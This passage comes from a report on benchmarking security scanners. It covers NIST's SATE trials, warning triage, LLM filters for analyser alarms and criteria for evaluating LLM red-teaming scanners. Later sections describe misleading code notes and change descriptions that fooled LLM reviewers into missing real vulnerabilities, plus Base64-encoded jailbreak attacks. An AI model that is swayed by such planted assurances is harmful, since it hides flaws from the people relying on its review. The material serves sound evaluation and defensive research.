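| Juliet, a synthetic suite | No | Yes | Yes | Recall, precision, coverage, discrimination, overlap |

For production software, NIST used Asterisk, a telephone exchange program with more than 500,000 lines of code, and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser with more than two million. Tools find plenty to report in programs of this size, but the programs also contain flaws that nobody has found.

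For the known vulnerabilities, the researchers took flaws in the same two programs from a public database and asked the toolmakers to run their tools on later, repaired versions as well. These flaws were real, and someone had considered them important enough to record. But database entries seldom give the exact lines at fault, and finding those lines took so long that the researchers had too few flaws for statistical analysis.

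Juliet comes from the US National Security Agency. Its first version had about 60,000 small test cases covering 177 types of weakness. A generator wraps each flaw in various code structures and also produces a version without the flaw. A program can therefore mark the tools' answers, but few programmers write code like Juliet's.

Juliet's ground truth was also less reliable than one would expect of a program-generated suite. The sixth round included a separate track for "sound" analysers, which are designed never to make an incorrect claim about the code. Any disagreement between such a tool and the answer key has to be investigated, since either could be wrong. Warnings from one of these tools, Frama-C, led the researchers to 38 supposedly correct test cases that contained errors. Frama-C and two other tools together exposed thousands of mistakes in the list of known flaws for Juliet 1.3,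 a version that already included many corrections.

### Discrimination, coverage and applicable recall

Precision is a poor measure on paired test cases. Suppose a suite has 100 flawed programs and a repaired version of each, and a tool flags all 200. It finds every flaw, so its recall is 100 per cent, and half its warnings are right, so its precision is 50 per cent. Neither score shows that the tool cannot distinguish flawed programs from repaired ones. In a real program, where nearly all the code is harmless, the same tool's precision would be close to zero.

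NIST therefore added the discrimination rate. A tool gets credit for a flaw only if it flags the flawed version and does not flag the repaired one. A tool that flags everything also flags the repaired versions, so its discrimination rate is 0 per cent.

The discrimination rate is related to the Youden index, J, which OWASP uses. Let D be the share of pairs in which the tool flags only the flawed version, and W the share in which it flags only the repaired one. Then:

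J = D − W

A tool that tosses a coin for every program is right about both programs in a quarter of the pairs, so D is 25 per cent. It is also wrong about both in a quarter of the pairs, so J is zero. A discrimination rate of 25 per cent can therefore reflect anything from pure luck to modest ability, depending on W.

Coverage is the share of the suite's weakness types that a tool reports at all. Applicable recall is recall on only those types, so a tool built to find memory errors is not penalised for missing weak passwords. Overlap is the share of flaws that more than one tool finds.

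### SATE V

Cohen and colleagues published the Juliet scores of eight tools that analysed C and C++ code. The last column, added for this report, is applicable recall multiplied by discrimination, for a reason explained below the table.

| Tool | Applicable recall | Coverage | Discrimination | Covered flaws found and told apart from the repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 21% | 29% | 74% | 16% |
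| B | 25% | 42% | 86% | 22% |
| C | 18% | 22% | 70% | 13% |
| D | 8% | 19% | 47% | 4% |
| E | 19% | 15% | 92% | 17% |
| F | 56% | 9% | 93% | 52% |
| G | 2% | 35% | 45% | 1% |
| H | 25% | 31% | 64% | 16% |

Each tool's discrimination rate must be a share of the flaws it found, because all eight rates are higher than the corresponding recall. A share of all the flaws could not exceed recall, since a tool has to find a flaw before it can tell it from its repair. Tool G's rate of 45 per cent therefore applies only to the 2 per cent of covered flaws that it found. For more than half of those, it also flagged the repaired code, which suggests that it was reacting to something the two versions had in common.

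Tool F found 56 per cent of the flaws it looked for, more than twice the share found by any other tool, but it covered only 9 per cent of the flaw types. Tool B found 25 per cent of the flaws it looked for and covered 42 per cent of the types. If every type were equally common, Tool F would find about 5 per cent of all the flaws in the suite and Tool B about 10 per cent. Tool F would still be the better choice for a team worried about one type of flaw that it covers. A single score such as the OWASP Benchmark's would not have shown this trade-off.

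All eight tools had similar precision, but their discrimination ranged from 45 to 93 per cent. Cohen and colleagues conclude that discrimination is the better measure when flawed and harmless cases are about equally common.

The tools' recall was generally higher on Juliet's synthetic code than on the known vulnerabilities in Asterisk and Wireshark, and their precision was higher on Juliet than on production code. Juliet's simpler code may explain both differences. Cohen and colleagues note that Tool A was an exception and did better on the known vulnerabilities.

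### Why "true" and "false" were not enough

To measure precision on production code, the researchers had to judge individual warnings, and for SATE V they reviewed a sample of 879. They found that labelling a warning true or false didn't adequately capture how it related to the weakness in the code. For example, a tool might correctly report that a function ignores an error, even though the error could never do any harm there. Counting this warning as a false positive would penalise the tool for a correct report, but counting it as a success would treat it as equal to a warning about a flaw that lets an attacker take over the program.

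The researchers used five categories instead:

- Security: the warning relates to a vulnerability that an attacker could exploit.
- Quality: the problem has no direct bearing on security but needs a developer's attention.
- Insignificant: the warning is true but doesn't matter.
- False: the warning is wrong.
- Unknown: the reviewers could not decide.

A tool's measured precision can depend more on which categories of warning are counted than on which tool is chosen. Suppose reviewers sort a tool's 100 warnings into 10 security, 30 quality, 25 insignificant, 25 false and 10 unknown. Its precision is 10 per cent if only security warnings count, 40 per cent if quality warnings count too, and 65 per cent if insignificant but true warnings are also included. A vendor could therefore accurately advertise 65 per cent precision for a tool that a security team would score at 10 per cent.

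The researchers also had to grade warnings about known bugs, because a tool may notice something near a bug without identifying it. In the sixth round, they recorded the steps that lead to each bug and compared them with the tools' warnings. A "match" reported the whole path to the bug, a "partial" warning identified one of its key steps, and an "alternate" one reported the same bug on a different branch of the program. All three counted as finding the bug, but a "hint", which might indirectly lead a reviewer to it, did not.

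On Wireshark, Tool D (the letters were reassigned for this round) found 13 of 75 bugs by this rule, a recall of 17 per cent. It also gave 12 hints, and counting them would have raised its recall to 33 per cent. Tools F and H each found 12 bugs, but nine of Tool H's warnings were full matches compared with only one of Tool F's, so a developer with Tool F's report would have had far more investigating to do.

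### Bugs injected into real programs

For SATE VI, NIST planted bugs in production software to try to combine three properties: realistic code, as many bugs as the researchers needed, and a known location for each planted bug.

An earlier US intelligence research programme had made 7,770 test cases by inserting snippets of faulty code into 16 open-source programs, but the snippets were unrelated to what the programs did. EvilCoder, another earlier method, used static analysis to find security checks and then weakened or removed them, without proving that the results were exploitable. Its use of static analysis may also favour some of the tools in a test of static analysers.

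NIST wanted bugs that used the program's own data, looked like a human programmer's mistakes and appeared only for a narrow range of inputs. A bug that broke the program all the time would be unrealistic, because the developers would have noticed it. NIST also wanted each bug to come with an input that triggered it, to prove it was real.

In Wireshark, the researchers used a program to search the source code for suitable places to add bugs, such as lines that write to a buffer (an area of memory set aside for data). They then added 26 bugs by hand to the 49 they had collected from Wireshark's public bug tracker. They also had to prevent "bug shadowing", in which one bug stops the program before it can reach another. Static analysers may have the same difficulty, since they may be unable to continue past a point where the program's behaviour becomes undefined. To check for shadowing, the researchers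 reran the triggering inputs for all the earlier bugs after adding each new one. If the wrong bug appeared and they could not easily fix the conflict, they removed the newest bug.

The tools found injected bugs much more often than bugs already in the code. The table shows results for the eight tools that found any bugs in Wireshark; three others found none. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

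| Tool | Existing bugs found (of 49) | Injected bugs found (of 26) |
|---|---|---|
| C | 9 (18%) | 8 (31%) |
| B | 8 (16%) | 5 (19%) |
| D | 5 (10%) | 8 (31%) |
| K | 5 (10%) | 3 (12%) |
| E | 3 (6%) | 9 (35%) |
| H | 3 (6%) | 9 (35%) |
| F | 1 (2%) | 11 (42%) |
| G | 0 (0%) | 8 (31%) |

On average, these eight tools found 29 per cent of the injected bugs and 9 per cent of the existing ones. The tools also ranked differently on the two sets. Tool F found the most injected bugs but only one existing bug, while Tool B was second on existing bugs and second from last on injected ones. Anyone who tested the tools only on injected bugs would have overstated every tool's recall and recommended the wrong tools. Some tools ranked next to each other differ by only one or two bugs, but chance is very unlikely to explain why Tool F found 11 of 26 injected bugs and 1 of 49 existing ones.

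The tools also appeared to distinguish buggy code from repaired code more reliably when the bugs were injected. The published rates imply that they wrongly flagged the repaired code after nine of 34 detections of existing bugs, but after only four of 61 detections of injected bugs.

Delaitre and colleagues think the injected bugs were simpler. They rated the complexity of all 75 bugs. On average, the eight tools found 50 per cent of the low-complexity bugs, most of which lay within a single function, but only 9 per cent of the medium-complexity bugs, which typically involved several functions. The ratings were partly subjective, but the drop is too large for that to matter much.

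The real gap may be even wider. For nine of the 26 injected bugs, the researchers added ten times the length of a data buffer to a valid memory address. A static analyser can hardly ever tell that the new address is invalid, and Delaitre and colleagues advise against using such bugs again. Judging by their corrected figures for Wireshark, no tool found any of the nine. Without those nine, the average recall on injected bugs would be about 45 per cent.

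The existing bugs are also an imperfect standard. They came from a public bug tracker, so tool makers could have looked them up, although the low scores give little reason to think any did. Before releasing the program, developers may also have fixed the bugs that static analysers find most easily. In that case, the tools would do better on code still being written than they did on these 49 bugs.

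### Faults in the planted bugs and their repairs

More automation led to more faults in the inserted bugs. For SQLite, a widely used database engine, the researchers let GrammaTech's program choose where to put 30 bugs. An attacker could not have controlled 26 of them, because they depended on a variable set once to a fixed value. Ten bugs meant to overflow a buffer instead requested zero bytes of memory, which could be a different kind of bug. The repairs to 14 bugs used a condition that could never be true, so the dangerous line remained but would never run. ShiftLeft's analyser did not ignore such code in the OWASP Benchmark, but some tools do, and they could pass such a test without recognising the repair.

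The bugs were also less varied than you would expect from their number. At the workshop, Paul Anderson pointed out that all the SQLite bugs came from five templates. Four of the templates ended in the same line, so when a tool flagged that line, nobody could tell which bug it had found.

Faulty repairs can distort the discrimination rate even when the bugs are real. In Sakai, a course management system, the researchers planted 30 SQL injection flaws by replacing a safe way of building a database query, which called `prepareStatement`, with an unsafe one that called `createStatement`. A tool could tell the two versions apart by searching for `createStatement`, without checking whether the program cleaned the visitor's input. Discrimination rates on Sakai ranged from 40 to 67 per cent among the tools that found anything, and Delaitre and colleagues suspect that this mismatch raised them. A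 better repair would have kept `createStatement` and filtered the input.

The scores on other programs varied just as widely. Among tools with at least one correct finding, the discrimination rate on DSpace, a system for storing documents, ranged from 0 to 87 per cent. On programs that contractors wrote for a US military hacking contest, recall ranged from 1 to 13 per cent. These programs used their own versions of standard functions, and the toolmakers may not have had time to configure their tools for these. Delaitre and colleagues therefore advise buyers to test tools on their own code.

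### Using several tools

The overlap in the bugs that tools find can help a team decide whether to buy a second tool. On Wireshark, Tools E, F and H each found every bug that Tool G found, so adding Tool G to any of them would have found no more bugs. Tools with little overlap find more flaws together. A warning is more likely to be right when tools with a lot of overlap agree on it, provided they use different methods.

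In SATE V, the tools mostly reported different defects in production code, whereas on Wireshark in SATE VI, half of the tools overlapped by more than 60 per cent. However, the SATE VI researchers counted only warnings about 75 known bugs, and several tools found the same easy ones. Measuring overlap on known bugs may therefore underestimate how much a second tool would add in practice.

### Delays between rounds

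The first three SATE rounds took place a year apart, but later ones took much longer as the analysis became more complex. NIST held the planning meeting for SATE V in March 2013, toolmakers ran their tools that year, and the workshop followed in March 2014. The report came out in 2018.

SATE VI was no faster. According to NIST's timetable, the toolmakers received the test cases on 29 October 2018 and had two months to run their tools. NIST held the workshop in September 2019, but the report, planned for the fourth quarter of that year, did not appear until June 2023. Delaitre and colleagues blame part of the delay on the difficulties with injecting bugs, including tracing each one by hand. They warn that some of their observations may already be out of date. A similar delay would be worse for LLM scanners, which change faster.

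The makers nevertheless benefited from the trials sooner than the public did. Several said at the 2019 workshop that they had used NIST's feedback to improve their tools. Most participants wanted a seventh round, and one proposal was to run every tool twice, first without customisation and then with it, much as Suto had done with web scanners.

The 2023 report still refers to a "potential SATE VII". It suggests that LLMs could write small test programs more realistic than Juliet's, or produce several versions of one program that do the same thing at different levels of complexity. NIST describes SATE as a recurring study, but it is unclear whether a seventh round has taken place.

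## The work of sorting scanner findings

After a scan, somebody has to decide which findings are real, which describe the same problem, how serious each problem is and who should fix it. This work, called triage, can take far longer than the scan. Researchers have studied it fairly often for static analysers, rarely for web scanners and hardly at all for LLM scanners.

### The 47,925 warnings of the first SATE

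The nine participants in NIST's first tool exposition returned 47,925 warnings on six open-source programs totalling about 440,000 lines of code. Okun and colleagues had planned to mark every warning as true or false and compile a master list of weaknesses. They dropped this plan because the warnings were more numerous and harder to judge than they had expected, and they had fewer people than they had hoped for. Six reviewers got through 5,899 warnings, or 12 per cent, mostly ones that the tools had rated as severe. They analysed only 1,743 of these by hand, less than 4 per cent of the total, and partly automated their analysis of the others.

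Reviewers took 4 to 10 minutes on average to analyse a warning by hand, though some warnings took less than a minute and others well over half an hour. At that pace, one person would have needed 3,200 to 8,000 hours, or roughly two to five years, to check all 47,925. A company would usually face fewer warnings. Steven Christey (2008), one of the reviewers, explained in a mailing-list post, *Re: The Static Analysis Market and You*, that the total included warnings from tools run in their default mode, from an early-generation tool called Flawfinder, and about programs written without security in mind.

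Christey also described why some warnings took so long. One was false on every operating system except possibly Solaris, where he needed to know whether a field in one of the system's data structures could exceed 47 bytes. He could not check every version. Other warnings concerned real bugs that might not matter, such as one in a program that only an administrator can run. Before NIST introduced its finer categories, the reviewers marked some of these warnings true and others false.

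Okun and colleagues later rechecked 30 of the warnings and found that they had marked five incorrectly, three as false and two as true. The sample was too small for a reliable error rate, but it shows that security-trained reviewers with access to the source code still made mistakes.

### One bug or twenty

The recheck also found 13 warnings that the reviewers should have merged with others about the same weakness. Merging was harder than they had expected because many weaknesses have no single location. In Nagios, a network monitoring program, two functions each freed a piece of memory, and two later lines seemed to use it again. One tool reported all four combinations as separate warnings, all of them false. Okun and colleagues concluded that four warnings were too many and one too few, but they found no natural way to group them into two. They estimated that only an eighth to a third of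 all weaknesses are simple enough to assign to one type and one or two lines of code.

In the most extreme case, about 70 warnings concerned a single line of a web server's code that copied text into a buffer. Dozens of other places in the program led to that line. The reviewers established that the buffer could not overflow, so they could dismiss all 70 warnings after one analysis. If the flaw had been real, a developer might have fixed it at that line, in a few of the functions that led to it, or in many separate places.

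Tools also describe the same problem differently. Christey describes a program that requests memory without checking whether it received any. One tool flagged the missing check, and another flagged the later line where the program would crash. When a faulty library function has 20 callers, one tool may report the function and another may report every caller. "Is it one bug or 20?" he asked. The answer affects a tool's apparent precision, its overlap with other tools and the number of tasks on a developer's list.

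### Suto's cost formula

Larry Suto tried to express all the human work around a web scan in one figure. His 2010 study, which SemiAccurate reprinted, uses this formula:

human time = training time + 15 minutes × false positives + 15 minutes × false negatives

False positives take time to check, and false negatives lead testers to trust the scanner less and do more testing by hand.

Suppose a site has 40 flaws. A scan without training finds 20 of them and raises 12 false alarms. Counting 15 minutes for each false alarm and each missed flaw, the total is 3 hours for false alarms and 5 hours for missed flaws, or 8 hours. The tester then spends 3 hours training the scanner, which now finds 28 flaws and raises the same number of false alarms. The total becomes 3 hours for training, 3 for false alarms and 3 for missed flaws, or 9 hours. By this measure the training was a waste of time, although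 it uncovered eight more flaws.

The result depends on the time assigned to each missed flaw. At 15 minutes each, the eight extra flaws account for two hours. At an hour each, the untrained scan would take 23 hours and the trained one 18, so training would save five hours. Suto acknowledged that 15 minutes could easily be too low for a false negative and said he had used it for simplicity. A tester seems unlikely to find an unknown flaw that quickly, and the formula leaves out the damage if an attacker finds it first. The tester also can't count false negatives on a real site.

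An average of 15 minutes per false positive is about right, at least judging by static analysers. The SATE reviewers took 4 to 10 minutes per warning. In *Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs*, Du, Feng and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers and code reviewers at the Chinese technology company Tencent, who estimated that each alarm takes up to two rounds of checking, at about 10 minutes a round. In *Sifting the Noise*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) spent about 20 hours labelling a sample of alerts, 48 of them by hand, or roughly 25 minutes for each of those 48. None of these figures comes from a web scanner. A tester can often check a web scanner's simpler findings by opening a link.

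An average time per false alarm can still overstate the work when false alarms repeat. By Suto's formula, the 317 false positives from the WebInspect scan of WackoPicko would take 79 hours to check, but many of them came from the same mistake about file paths, and a tester who recognised the pattern could dismiss them together. The formula also leaves out the time spent checking real findings, although the tester does not know in advance which ones are real. In the trained scan above, checking the 28 real findings would add 7 hours.

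Suto found training impractical for sites with more than about 50 to 100 links. SemiAccurate's second instalment reports that Hailstorm, the product that gained most from training, took two to three times as long to train as most of its rivals.

### Which warnings developers act on

A correct finding is of little use if nobody fixes the flaw. For the 2013 paper *Why Don't Software Developers Use Static Analysis Tools to Find Bugs?*, Brittany Johnson and three colleagues interviewed 20 developers. All 20 thought static analysis tools were worthwhile, but false positives and badly presented warnings discouraged their use.

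Coverity, which sold a static analyser, had described the same problem from the seller's side in *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010). In the company's experience, customers began to ignore the tool when more than about 30 per cent of its reports were false. They then dismissed complicated real bugs as false alarms, which lowered their trust further. The 30 per cent figure is a vendor's rule of thumb, not an experimental result. For years Coverity left out checks for some concurrency errors because they were harder to explain to customers than to find.

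In 2009 Google engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from FindBugs, a free analyser for Java. According to *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google*, a 2018 paper by Caitlin Sadowski and four colleagues, the engineers filed bug reports for 44 per cent of these warnings but fixed only 16 per cent. Many of the warnings were correct but not important enough for anyone to change the code.

Google therefore adopted a broader term, "effective false positive", for any report after which the developer takes no positive action. A correct warning counts as false if the developer does not understand it or does not care about it, but a mistaken warning does not count as false if it leads the developer to tidy up confusing code. Suppose an analyser gives 100 warnings, 90 of them correct, and developers act on 40 of the correct ones and none of the others. The false-positive rate is 10 per cent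 by the usual definition and 60 per cent by Google's. Google requires checks shown during code review to keep their effective false-positive rate below 10 per cent.

This definition is useful for deciding which warnings to show to busy people. It is less suitable for measuring a security tool, because a correct warning about a serious hole counts as a false positive if the developer ignores it. A check for a rare and dangerous flaw could fail Google's test because developers find the flaw hard to understand.

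Timing also makes a large difference. Google asked developers about the same kinds of error at two stages. They considered 74 per cent of the errors to be real problems when the warning appeared as they compiled new code, but only 21 per cent when the code was already in the shared repository. *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook* (2019), by Dino Distefano and three colleagues, reports an even larger difference for the company's analyser Infer. Developers fixed almost none of the bugs assigned to them after overnight runs, but more than 70 per cent when the same analysis commented on code changes during review. The team gave two reasons: developers find it hard to return to code they have stopped thinking about, and an overnight list often reaches the wrong person. This was a change in practice, not a controlled trial, but the increase is too large to dismiss.

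### False alarms in current tools

Recently measured false-alarm rates are still far above Coverity's 30 per cent. Du and colleagues collected 433 alarms that Tencent's own analyser had raised on the company's advertising software, and 328, or 76 per cent, were false. The share exceeded 90 per cent when they counted the cases they had to leave out, mostly because the surrounding code was missing. Tencent accepts this because it would rather check too many alarms than miss a bug. Xiong and Zhang sampled 50 alerts that CodeQL, a widely used analyser, had raised on open-source Java projects, and 31, or 62 per cent, were false.

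In *An Empirical Analysis of CodeQL False Positives and Query Refinements*, Sajadi, Dutta and Chatterjee (2026) ran CodeQL on 167 vulnerable versions of Java programs. They counted 19,456 false alerts from the ten noisiest of CodeQL's 124 checks, an average of about 117 per version. Three fifths came from one check, which looks for user input that ends up in log files. The total is probably somewhat too high, because it includes every alert unrelated to the one known vulnerability in each version, and some of those could be real flaws that nobody had recorded.

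Sajadi and colleagues then reviewed 500 of the reported paths and locations by hand to find out what had gone wrong. In 37 per cent of cases, CodeQL had missed a check or cleaning step that made the code safe. Another 29 per cent were in harmless settings, such as test code, and in 28 per cent CodeQL was wrong about whether an attacker could control the data.

Rewriting the checks to recognise these patterns removed 82 per cent of the 500 reviewed cases but only 16 per cent of all the reported paths and locations. Many false alarms depend on details of one project, such as its own login system, so a general rule doesn't catch them. The new rules also removed one of only eight true positives. When two AI coding agents adapted the rules to new projects, they succeeded in 56 and 62 per cent of tasks, compared with 28 per cent each when they started from nothing.

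### LLMs as filters

A company can also ask an LLM to read each finding and discard the false ones. In Du and colleagues' tests, this cost from about a tenth of a cent to 12 cents per alarm, and the longest average time was under two minutes. But every filter that removes false alarms may also discard real flaws, as the table shows. Several of the table's percentages are calculated from the published results.

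| Findings | Filter | False alarms removed | Real flaws discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent's advertising software | LLM4PFA with GPT-4o | 98% | 25% |
| Tencent's advertising software | LLM4PFA with Claude Opus 4 | 94% | 12% |
| OWASP Benchmark | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 94% | 22% |
| Open-source Java projects | OpenHands with GPT-5 | 93% | 67% (12 of 18) |
| Open-source Java projects | OpenHands with DeepSeek Chat | 39% | 0% (0 of 19) |
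| Open-source C and C++ projects | SWE-agent with Claude Sonnet 4 | 95% | 4% (1 of 28) |

LLM4PFA combines an LLM with static analysis to check whether the program could ever follow the path an alarm describes. The agents SWE-agent and OpenHands can open other files and gather evidence before they decide. All the models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

Whether the filter is worth using depends again on how serious a missed flaw is. At Tencent, a second person confirms every alarm that the first reviewer considers false. If each review takes 10 minutes, the 433 alarms would take about 127 hours. With Claude Opus 4 as the filter, about 112 alarms would remain and take about 22 hours. The company would save 105 hours and miss about 13 real bugs, or roughly eight hours saved per missed bug. That is well worth it if each missed flaw counts as 15 minutes, as Suto has it,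 but not if the flaw exposes customers' payment details.

The lost bugs would also be hard to recover, because they would make up only about 4 per cent of the discarded alarms. A reviewer who checked 50 discarded alarms would expect to find two bugs.

Wrongly dismissed flaws can be concentrated in particular types. On the OWASP Benchmark, the agent wrongly dismissed 314 real flaws. It dismissed only 0.4 per cent of the XSS flaws and 1.1 per cent of the SQL injections, where it could follow the attacker's input through the code, but 77 per cent of the weak encryption flaws and 84.5 per cent of the weak hashing flaws (scrambling data with an outdated method). Xiong and Zhang suggest that the agent sometimes treated the cryptographic flaws as lapses in good practice rather than as exploitable. A team could reasonably let such an agent sort its injection findings but have people review the cryptographic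 ones.

The good result on C and C++ code is encouraging because the model could not have memorised flaws that became public after its training. But the result comes from only 50 alerts, and the two people who labelled them initially disagreed on seven. The agent's accuracy fell from 96 to 44 per cent when it could not read other files.

*ZeroFalse* (2025), a study of nine LLMs as filters, reports large gains in precision "without compromising recall". But some filters in the table did lose recall.

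One possible reason LLM filters discard real flaws is that LLMs too readily accept claims that code is safe. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) gave eleven model configurations vulnerable and repaired functions with notes from a static analyser, some of which they had falsified. False notes that a safety check was present reduced detection of real vulnerabilities by up to 19 percentage points compared with true notes. False notes that a check was missing never significantly reduced accuracy, because the models looked for the check and found it. An LLM filter may therefore be better at catching an analyser's false alarms than at noticing when it wrongly reports that code is safe.

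Telling the models to be sceptical did not help reliably. In a test on 300 new pairs, Liu and Gao had one model verify each note in a separate step and then showed it which notes had failed. This raised its accuracy under false assurances by 12 points, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been due to chance. They also cite a study in which attackers used misleading descriptions of code changes to hide 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from LLM reviewers. A company that filters findings with an LLM therefore gives attackers another target.

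### What is known about sorting LLM findings

No published study appears to have timed people as they sorted the findings of an LLM scan. The scanners' public issue trackers are a poor substitute, because users report particular faults there and seldom record how many findings they checked or how long it took. Noumi and colleagues describe refusals that their tool had reported as jailbreaks, but they do not say how long the checking took.

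The garak scans by Erez and colleagues produced about 2,600 responses each. If an evaluator flagged a third of the responses from one scan, someone would have about 850 findings to read. At a guessed one to five minutes per finding, that would take roughly 14 to 70 hours.

The closest thing to a field study is *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues, 2026), which reports on interviews with 22 people about their red-teaming work. Fifteen were PhD students and only three came from industry. The researchers chose participants for their work with sets of attack prompts, not for running scanners. The participants' experience may differ a good deal from that of a company's security team.

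The interviewees also struggled with volume. One had helped to run a competition that produced more than 2 million chats, too many for people to read. At a minute each, reading them would take one person about 20 years. Another said that human evaluators were hard to recruit even for the final step. Only eight of the 22 interviewees described any human checking of results, and most had no particular criteria for choosing the checkers.

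Much of the difficulty was in deciding what had happened, for example when an attack worked only once or a reply mixed a refusal with harmful details. Judging some findings required knowledge that computer scientists lack. Two interviewees could not decide whether a reply containing Ed Sheeran's lyrics infringed copyright. Another did not know whether to count questions about smoking cannabis as harmful, because the law differed between his home country and the country where he worked, and another pointed out that only a specialist can tell whether instructions for making poison gas are accurate. Yet none of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

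### Duplicates, severity and repair

Duplicates are harder to merge in an LLM scan than in a static one. The SATE reviewers could see that 70 warnings referred to the same line of code. Successful prompts don't point to a line of code, so the only evidence that two of them expose the same weakness is that they look alike or that the same fix stops both. Prompt collections make this worse, as one of Alvarado Garcia and colleagues' interviewees noted of BeaverTails, a widely used set that lists more than 100 harmful actions, most of them rewordings of one another.

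Suppose a scanner reports 60 successful attacks, all in Base64, covering six subjects such as weapons and fraud. One reviewer might record a single weakness, a failure to recognise encoded requests, and another might record six, one for each subject. If decoding Base64 before the safety check stops all 60, the first reviewer was right for practical purposes. If it stops the weapons requests but not the fraud ones, the model probably also answers questions about fraud in plain text. The team often can't tell how many weaknesses there are until it has tried a repair.

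Severity is also less settled for LLM findings than for XSS. The SATE reviewers graded XSS flaws on a five-point scale. A flaw got the highest grade if the program did not filter even angle brackets, a lower one if the attacker first needed an administrator's account, and the lowest if the attacker's text never reached the page. The reviewers admitted to applying the grades inconsistently, but each grade referred to something they could look up in the code. No scale for LLM findings has won similar acceptance, and an interviewee in the red-teaming study said that "jailbreaks aren't always as harmful as they seem".

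An attack's success rate is a poor guide to its severity. An attack that produces usable instructions for a poison once in 500 attempts can be more severe than one that produces an insult half the time, because a program can repeat the first attack until it works. A reviewer has to weigh how much damage the answer could do, how easily an attacker could repeat the attempt, and who can reach the system.

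The remaining task is to assign the repair. A model has no faulty line of code to fix, and a company that rents one can't retrain it. The company's developers can only change the instructions, add a filter, restrict what the model may do, or report the problem to the provider and wait. If an agent can open another customer's orders, the best choice is to restrict its access, which is an ordinary software fix. If the model gives a harmful answer, the other measures may stop one kind of attack and leave others working, as Reflex-Guard's decoding step did.

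Filters also create new errors. Suppose a filter stops a reported attack but also blocks 0.5 per cent of harmless messages. A service that handles 100,000 messages a day would then block about 500 harmless ones. Whoever sorts the findings has to decide whether the attack is serious enough to justify that, and a scan made up only of attack prompts doesn't measure how often the filter blocks harmless messages.

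## How to evaluate an LLM scanner

Anyone choosing an LLM scanner needs to know which weaknesses it finds, how often it raises false alarms and how much work it takes to run. No official body appears to publish such measurements, but web security researchers have worked out most of what a test would need. NIST compared flawed code with repaired code, Chen kept some WAVSEP cases secret, and Doupé and colleagues ran each scanner with three levels of help. Official and community criteria for security tools are less useful because most describe a good tool without explaining how to measure one.

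### What the published criteria require

In January 2008 NIST published a minimum specification for web scanners. Black, Fong and colleagues (2008), in *Software Assurance Tools*, set six mandatory requirements. A scanner must:

- identify every type of vulnerability listed in an annex
- report an attack that demonstrates the vulnerability
- give the attack's location, inputs and context
- use a name equivalent to the one in the annex
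- log in to the application and stay logged in
- have "an acceptably low false positive rate"

The last requirement sets no numerical threshold, so a vendor and a customer could disagree about whether a scanner meets it. The annex is also less demanding than it looks, because one criterion for including a type of flaw was that tools could already recognise it. In 2004, OWASP made a similar objection to the security vendors' own criteria.

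Other parts of the specification would suit LLM scanners. A finding should come with everything needed to repeat the attack, which for a language model means the whole conversation, the model version and the settings. Black and colleagues also wanted scanners to warn users about any technology they could not fully test. An LLM scanner that cannot test an agent's tools should give the same warning.

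The Web Application Security Consortium took a different approach in October 2009, when it released a set of evaluation criteria that its *Announcing the Web Application Security Scanner Evaluation Criteria v1* (2009) describes as vendor-neutral. Ory (2009), who worked on the project, explains that users pick the features they care about from a long list, give each one a weight and score the products themselves. The weights allow for different needs, but a tool can still score well for a feature that doesn't work. Five of the scanners in Khalil's 2018 test would have earned a tick for filling in registration forms, even though each created more than 100 accounts and never logged in.

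The closest current equivalent is OWASP's *Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0*, from February 2026, which covers consultants and automated tools. According to Help Net Security's *Picking an AI red teaming vendor is getting harder*, the criteria include reproducible multi-turn tests, original findings and human verification of severe findings. The warning signs include stock jailbreak collections presented as original work, promises of complete coverage, and tests that check a model's text but not its tool calls.

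This advice should help buyers reject weak vendors quickly. But most of the metrics that Help Net Security lists, such as the jailbreak success rate and the rate of unsafe tool calls, measure the target rather than the scanner. If two scanners reported jailbreak rates of 10 and 30 per cent for the same chatbot, the figures wouldn't show which scanner was right. Checking only the severe findings also wouldn't reveal any attacks the scanner missed.

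The German security firm usd thinks the guide gives automated tools too much prominence and neglects the websites and servers around an AI system. In *OWASP Vendor Evaluation Criteria for AI Red Teaming Providers & Tooling v1.0* (2026), it also objects to the division into simple and advanced systems, since even a simple chatbot may handle sensitive data. The firm sells manual penetration tests, so it has a commercial interest in the first criticism, but the other two are reasonable.

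Government guidance mostly covers how to test AI models, rather than how to evaluate the tools that test them. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced a draft on benchmarks in January 2026. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, built on that draft in July. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample, considering whether a test has enough items, and keeping the questions or answers private. The document excludes red-team testing, but all three recommendations also apply to LLM scanners.

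NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) announced a more flexible draft in August, a four-stage method for organisations to design their own assessments. *AI Red Teaming*, from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, argues that AI evaluation should be part of established software testing because AI systems are software.

### Preparing the targets

The test needs pairs of targets, one with a planted weakness and one with that weakness repaired, so that a tool gains nothing by flagging everything. *Building a Test Suite for Web Application Scanners* (Fong, Gaucher and colleagues, 2008) describes a similar test application, built at NIST, in which the tester can switch each type of vulnerability on or off and choose how strong the defences against it are. In the paper's experiments, the suite showed differences in the scanners' detection rates.

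An LLM version could use an email assistant that looks up customers' orders. In the repaired version, the look-up tool checks that an order belongs to the customer who is asking. The weak version lacks that check but has the same model, instructions and documents. A program checks the outgoing mail for leaked orders. The tester could make the task harder by adding an instruction not to reveal other people's orders, then a filter on outgoing messages, though neither fully replaces the missing check.

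Before using a pair, the tester should confirm that at least one attack works on the weak version and fails on the repaired one. A tool must not be able to tell the versions apart by an incidental difference, such as the function name that distinguished them in NIST's Sakai test. The pairs also need to differ from one another. Forty pairs made from five templates, like the bugs that NIST planted in SQLite, provide much less information than forty separate ones.

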